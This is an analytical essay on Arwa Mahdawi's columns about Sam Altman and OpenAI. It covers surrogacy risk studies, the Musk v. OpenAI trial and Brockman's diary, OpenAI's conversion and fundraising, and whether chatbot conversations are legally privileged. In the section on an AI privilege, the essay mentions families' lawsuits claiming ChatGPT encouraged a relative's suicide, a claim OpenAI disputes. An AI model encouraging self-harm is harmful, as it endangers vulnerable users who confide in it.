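In the same conversation Altman predicted that some people would form "problematic" parasocial relationships with AI, one-sided attachments like those fans have to celebrities, and said society would have to work out new guardrails. TechRadar's editor thought he was disclaiming responsibility for a problem his company was creating. Freedman reports that Ying Xu, who studies education at Harvard, says AI companions that ask children questions can improve their comprehension and vocabulary, but that AI could also hinder their language and social development because it cannot fully recreate conversation with a person. Those risks might arise if a parent let ChatGPT talk with a child in their place, but not if the parent only asked it about crawling.

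### Surrogates and paid domestic workers

Mahdawi's second argument is about labour. She wrote that executives who urge people to have children do not mention surrogates and paid domestic workers. Altman is enthusiastic about parenthood, or "extremely kid-pilled" in the phrase Fast Company Middle East quotes. Mahdawi's criticism concerns what such enthusiasts say in public, so it does not depend on how any of them runs a household.

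She drew on research into surrogates' health, and the wider literature partly supports her. In gestational surrogacy, the usual form today, doctors implant an embryo that is not genetically related to the surrogate. *Obstetric Characteristics and Outcomes of Gestational Carrier Pregnancies*, a 2024 meta-analysis, combined six studies that compared 28,300 surrogate pregnancies with 1,270,662 others. Surrogates had higher odds than pregnant women in general of hypertensive disorders, which are blood-pressure conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Preterm birth and low birth weight were about as common as in other pregnancies from assisted reproduction. Severe complications and deaths among surrogates were rare.

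Surrogacy is so uncommon that its rarest harms are difficult to estimate precisely. In *Adverse Perinatal Outcomes Based on Gestational Surrogacy Status*, Xie, Im and colleagues (2025) searched a large Californian health system's clinical notes from 2008 to 2023 and identified 1,109 of 636,300 pregnancies (0.17%) as surrogate. A complication that affects one woman in a thousand would occur about once in a group that size.

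It is also unclear how much of the added risk comes from surrogacy. *Gestational surrogacy at a moral crossroads* (2026) describes a study by Woo and colleagues that compared surrogate pregnancies with the same women's own spontaneously conceived ones. The surrogate pregnancies had higher rates of preterm birth, low birth weight and several obstetric complications. Comparing each woman with herself removes lasting differences between women, such as a family history of high blood pressure, but not the effects of IVF or of being older the second time. The 2026 paper cautions against automatically blaming surrogacy for the difference.

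This distinction makes little practical difference to the surrogate, since she would not have had IVF if she were not carrying someone else's child. She takes on a real, mostly moderate medical risk so that other people can become parents. That is enough for Mahdawi's argument, which depends only on the work being significant and the people promoting parenthood leaving it out. The evidence does not support the claim that surrogacy is usually dangerous.

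The link to ChatGPT is weaker. Altman's anecdote credits software with helping a new parent cope, while Mahdawi wanted credit for the people who do physical work. But praising a chatbot for answering questions takes nothing directly from the people who carry pregnancies and change nappies, and her complaint applies equally to executives who have never discussed AI in connection with babies.

### Kate Aronoff's objection

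By October 2026, Altman was giving another round of interviews. In one, he told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. In the New Republic article *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) objected less to the remark than to the attention it received. She argued that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies.

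Others on the left had made similar arguments that spring. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) responded to the New Yorker's long investigation of Altman by arguing that the AI industry would require scale and speed whoever led it. The journalist Karen Hao argued that focusing on whether Altman or Musk was less trustworthy distracted from the deeper problem, according to a summary of AInauten's *The Elon Musk v Sam Altman battle is a distraction*.

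Much of this is persuasive. A more modest chief executive would not make ChatGPT better at spotting a sick baby, and might attract less scrutiny while selling the same product. But Altman's character still matters, because the public has to rely heavily on OpenAI's word as long as the company decides what to test and publish. The doubts his own colleagues raised about his candour are an argument for outside rules.

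Aronoff's objection applies to part of Mahdawi's column. Mahdawi complained that Altman was getting free publicity, then repeated a talk-show anecdote under a headline that named him. Aronoff's article has the same problem, since it also ran under the title *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* The two writers plainly agree that he is treated too leniently.

The objection largely does not apply to the argument about surrogates and domestic workers, which concerns working conditions and who gets left out of public debate. Nor does it largely apply to the evidence about trust, because Mahdawi quoted Altman there for what he knows about his product. A regulator could use the same quotation. If the head of the company says that people trust ChatGPT more than its accuracy warrants, it is reasonable to require OpenAI to publish how often ChatGPT gets questions about children's health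 wrong.

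## The May 2026 column on the Musk trial, OpenAI's turn to profit and chatbot privacy

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified for two days, and Musk's lawyers confronted him with a private diary from 2017.

Mahdawi's column "Beware what you tell your AI chatbot. It's not a shrink – it's a snitch" appeared on 13 May, near the end of the trial. She quoted two passages from Brockman's diary. In one he asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" In the other he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk. She briefly summarised the two sides' positions, then moved from the diary to the private things people tell chatbots, and warned that these could end up in court too.

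The column is about privacy and uses the trial mainly to introduce that subject. This is reasonable for a short piece, but a few sentences can't explain how a charity came to have shareholders, and readers who don't know that history could easily misread the diary.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI was purely a charity until March 2019, when it created a capped-profit company. In December 2024 it proposed removing the cap on investors' returns by turning that company into a public benefit corporation, a type of US company that may make profits for shareholders but must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have lost control under the first version of the plan. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

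The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. By late 2026, as new investors bought in, the Foundation's share had fallen to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%.

The Foundation has power over OpenAI regardless of the size of its stake. The attorneys general allowed the conversion on conditions that included the Foundation's right to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

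These powers are real, at least formally. But the nonprofit board also had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and it could not keep him out. The Foundation's board and the company's board also share most of their members, so the directors are mostly supervising themselves. The conditions required only that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board.

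### Musk's claims and the verdict

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status.

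OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also said that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, provided he ran it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted his control to pass to his children when he died.

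On 18 May, five days after Mahdawi's column, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not settle any of this. They had deliberated for less than two hours, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. Musk had three years to sue, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that jurors thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

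Musk called the outcome a technicality. He wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) points out that jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. They therefore did not find that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but OpenAI also can't claim that they approved of its conduct.

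Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the judge suggested that Musk would struggle because the date he learned of the plans is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Searches found no report of a filing or a ruling by early December 2026.

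Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in a separate case, accusing it of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters. This competition case has no direct bearing on whether OpenAI betrayed a charity.

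### Funding and the delayed stock listing

The verdict removed one obstacle to selling shares to the public. Within weeks OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, when investors valued it at $852 billion, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026, and the company went back to private investors.

That has been harder than OpenAI expected. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and OpenAI cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported the first instalment in early November. By December OpenAI had given investors more time to commit the rest. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients were interested, according to Faisal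 (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. OpenAI has also delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

The company has just raised $11 billion, so it is "struggling" only in a relative sense. At the lower valuation, the Foundation's 22.5% would still be worth about $280 billion, so it is hard to argue that the conversion left the charity poor. The better complaint is that a listing would add many more shareholders who expect a return, which would put more pressure on directors who are supposed to put the mission first.

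### What Brockman's diary proves

The diary entries date from 2017, when OpenAI's founders had concluded that a charity could not raise enough money for the computing power they needed. Musk wanted full control of any company they set up. By Brockman's account, when the others refused, Musk grabbed a painting of a Tesla that Ilya Sutskever had commissioned for him as a friendly gesture and started to storm out. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, a TechCrunch report, describes the scene and gives the lines around both passages Mahdawi quoted.

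The question about $1 billion came up while Brockman was considering whether to break with Musk and whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose. He told the court he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. This is believable but doesn't help him much, because it means he was thinking about personal wealth while deciding the future of a charity. Wealth was not necessarily his main motive, though. He could have wanted to be rich and also been right that OpenAI needed more money than donors would give.

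Brockman's stake is now worth almost $30 billion. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked why Brockman, who once said $1 billion would be enough, had not given the other $29 billion to the charity. Brockman replied that the nonprofit held more than $150 billion in OpenAI equity, all of it built up since Musk left. That is a good answer to the charge that he robbed the charity, but it doesn't explain why he needed thirty times the sum he had named. Molo also brought up a $100,000 donation to OpenAI that Brockman had promised in emails but never made.

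In the passage about stealing the nonprofit, Brockman was describing something he thought was wrong. He went on to say that converting to a "b-corp" (the founders' term for a company with a public purpose) without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He testified that the issue at the time was whether to throw Musk off the board, and they never did. Musk resigned in February 2018.

But thirteen months later, OpenAI did set up a profit-making company without Musk. Whether Brockman did what he had called morally bankrupt depends on how much difference Musk's departure made. Musk says the founders made a fool of him, while OpenAI says that he left voluntarily and supported its plan to raise billions, though he expected it to fail. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody took the nonprofit from him.

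Four months before Mahdawi's column, OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and accused Musk of cherry-picking. On two points the context clearly favours OpenAI. Musk's court filing quoted Brockman's line that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" as a sign of concealment. But Brockman was explaining why they should not make that promise: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk also said in the filing that he had insisted on an "essentially" philanthropic organisation. In the notes of the call it cites, he asks in the same sentence how to turn the nonprofit into a "B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary US company).

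Other lines are still awkward for OpenAI. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also predicted that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI says the founders had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a company. If Musk knew everything, it is hard to see why Brockman would have called that story correct. OpenAI's version is selective too, since it chose which extracts to publish and left a gap in the middle of this entry.

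Yuan (2026) reports in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman testified he never made a commitment to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The diary is consistent with that. It is good evidence that the founders were considering a for-profit in 2017 and felt uneasy about how candid they were being with Musk, but it is weak evidence of theft, because the records from those months also show Musk negotiating for a for-profit he would control. Mahdawi quotes two passages from the diary without this background, which makes them sound more like a confession than they are.

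### Are chatbot conversations privileged?

Brockman told the court that the publicity was "very painful" and that he had never meant the world to see the diary. Musk's lawyers obtained it through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, even private ones. The episode therefore supports a broader warning than the one Mahdawi drew, since a paper notebook would have been no safer than a chatbot.

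Chatbots make the problem worse. The company that runs the chatbot has a copy of the conversation, so the user can't simply burn it like a notebook. Chatbots also ask follow-up questions and respond warmly, so people probably confide more in them than they would in a notebook. About one in three American adults now turns to chatbots for personal guidance, according to Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here’s Why* (2026).

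Whether such conversations can reach a jury depends on whether they are privileged and whether they are admissible. Legal privilege keeps certain conversations, such as those with a lawyer, out of court however relevant they are. To be admissible, material must, among other things, be relevant and not unfairly prejudicial, and someone must be able to show who wrote it. For example, two days before Musk's trial began, he texted Brockman that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The text was not privileged and OpenAI's lawyers made it public, but the jury was not shown it.

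Mahdawi is right that conversations with a chatbot are generally not privileged. The leading ruling is *United States v. Heppner*, from February 2026. Bradley Heppner, a financier facing fraud charges that he denied, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. He later sent them to his lawyers and argued that they were privileged. Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, disagreed. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. He also found that sending the reports to lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

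Rakoff also rejected work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Rakoff left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

In the same month a court in Michigan reached a different result. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case, the company wanted to see what the plaintiff, who was representing herself, had typed into ChatGPT about her lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused. He treated her material as work product and ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not count as showing her preparations to her opponent. The two rulings do not flatly contradict each other, since a person without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's work herself. Neither ruling binds other courts, but they suggest that Mahdawi's warning has exceptions, at least for people preparing a case.

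Neither case involved someone talking about their personal troubles, the kind of conversation Mahdawi's headline suggests. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts, but it covers licensed professionals, and chatbots are not licensed. The contrast between a shrink and a snitch is still too simple, because therapists in California, for example, may have to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

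Prosecutors have begun using ChatGPT records. In October 2025 they charged a man with starting the fire that grew into the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. They alleged that he had asked ChatGPT for an image of a burning city months earlier, and that on the night he started the fire he had asked whether someone is at fault if their cigarette causes a fire. He pleaded not guilty. An image of a fire is not by itself evidence of arson, and his lawyers could argue that it would prejudice a jury. The lack of privilege does not settle whether the image is admissible.

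People who have done nothing wrong can also have their conversations handed over in someone else's lawsuit. On 13 May 2025, exactly a year before Mahdawi's column, a magistrate judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That requirement ended for new conversations in September. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers and other plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names does protect users, but people often describe themselves in what they type.

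### What OpenAI keeps and reports

OpenAI's published policy is to keep a conversation until the user deletes it, then erase it within 30 days unless the company has a legal or security reason to keep it. Temporary chats also disappear within 30 days. Authorised staff and contractors can read some conversations, for instance to investigate abuse. The company says it requires a search warrant or equivalent before giving American police the content of a conversation.

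OpenAI sometimes reports users to the police without being asked. It said in August 2025 that human reviewers read conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and may alert the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

This is the closest OpenAI comes to being a snitch, and its critics have attacked it for reporting too little. Months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the company had banned the shooter's account over violent content without telling the police. After the killings, it promised to refer more cases. Doing so might prevent a death, but Mahdawi's warning is a useful reminder that it would also mean strangers reading more conversations and police visiting more people who were only venting.

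Federal agents found Heppner's conversations with Claude on devices they had seized from him. Anthropic did not have to hand over anything, so the case does not fit the image of a chatbot as a snitch.

### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

Altman had given much the same warning ten months before Mahdawi. According to Scientific American's *Why ChatGPT Shouldn’t Be Your Therapist*, in late July 2025 he cautioned people against using ChatGPT as a therapist because of the privacy risk. He told the podcaster Theo Von that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce users' most sensitive conversations, which he called "very screwed up". He thought talking to an AI should have the same legal protection as talking to a therapist.

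There is a good argument for this. The Supreme Court protected psychotherapy because patients will not speak frankly if they fear disclosure, and people who can't afford a therapist may have an even greater need to speak frankly to something. But the therapists who get that protection are trained and licensed, and can lose their licences, while ChatGPT has no equivalent. OpenAI also lets some of its staff read conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they are confidential.

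OpenAI would also benefit from the change. Families have sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's suicide. OpenAI disputes the claim, and the families' main evidence is the conversations. If OpenAI could invoke a privilege, it could hide the record of its own product's behaviour. Therapy privilege is a better model because it belongs to the patient, and after the patient dies, their representative can usually waive it. Even that version would have made the newspapers' copyright case harder, because they could hardly have asked the users behind 20 million conversations for permission.
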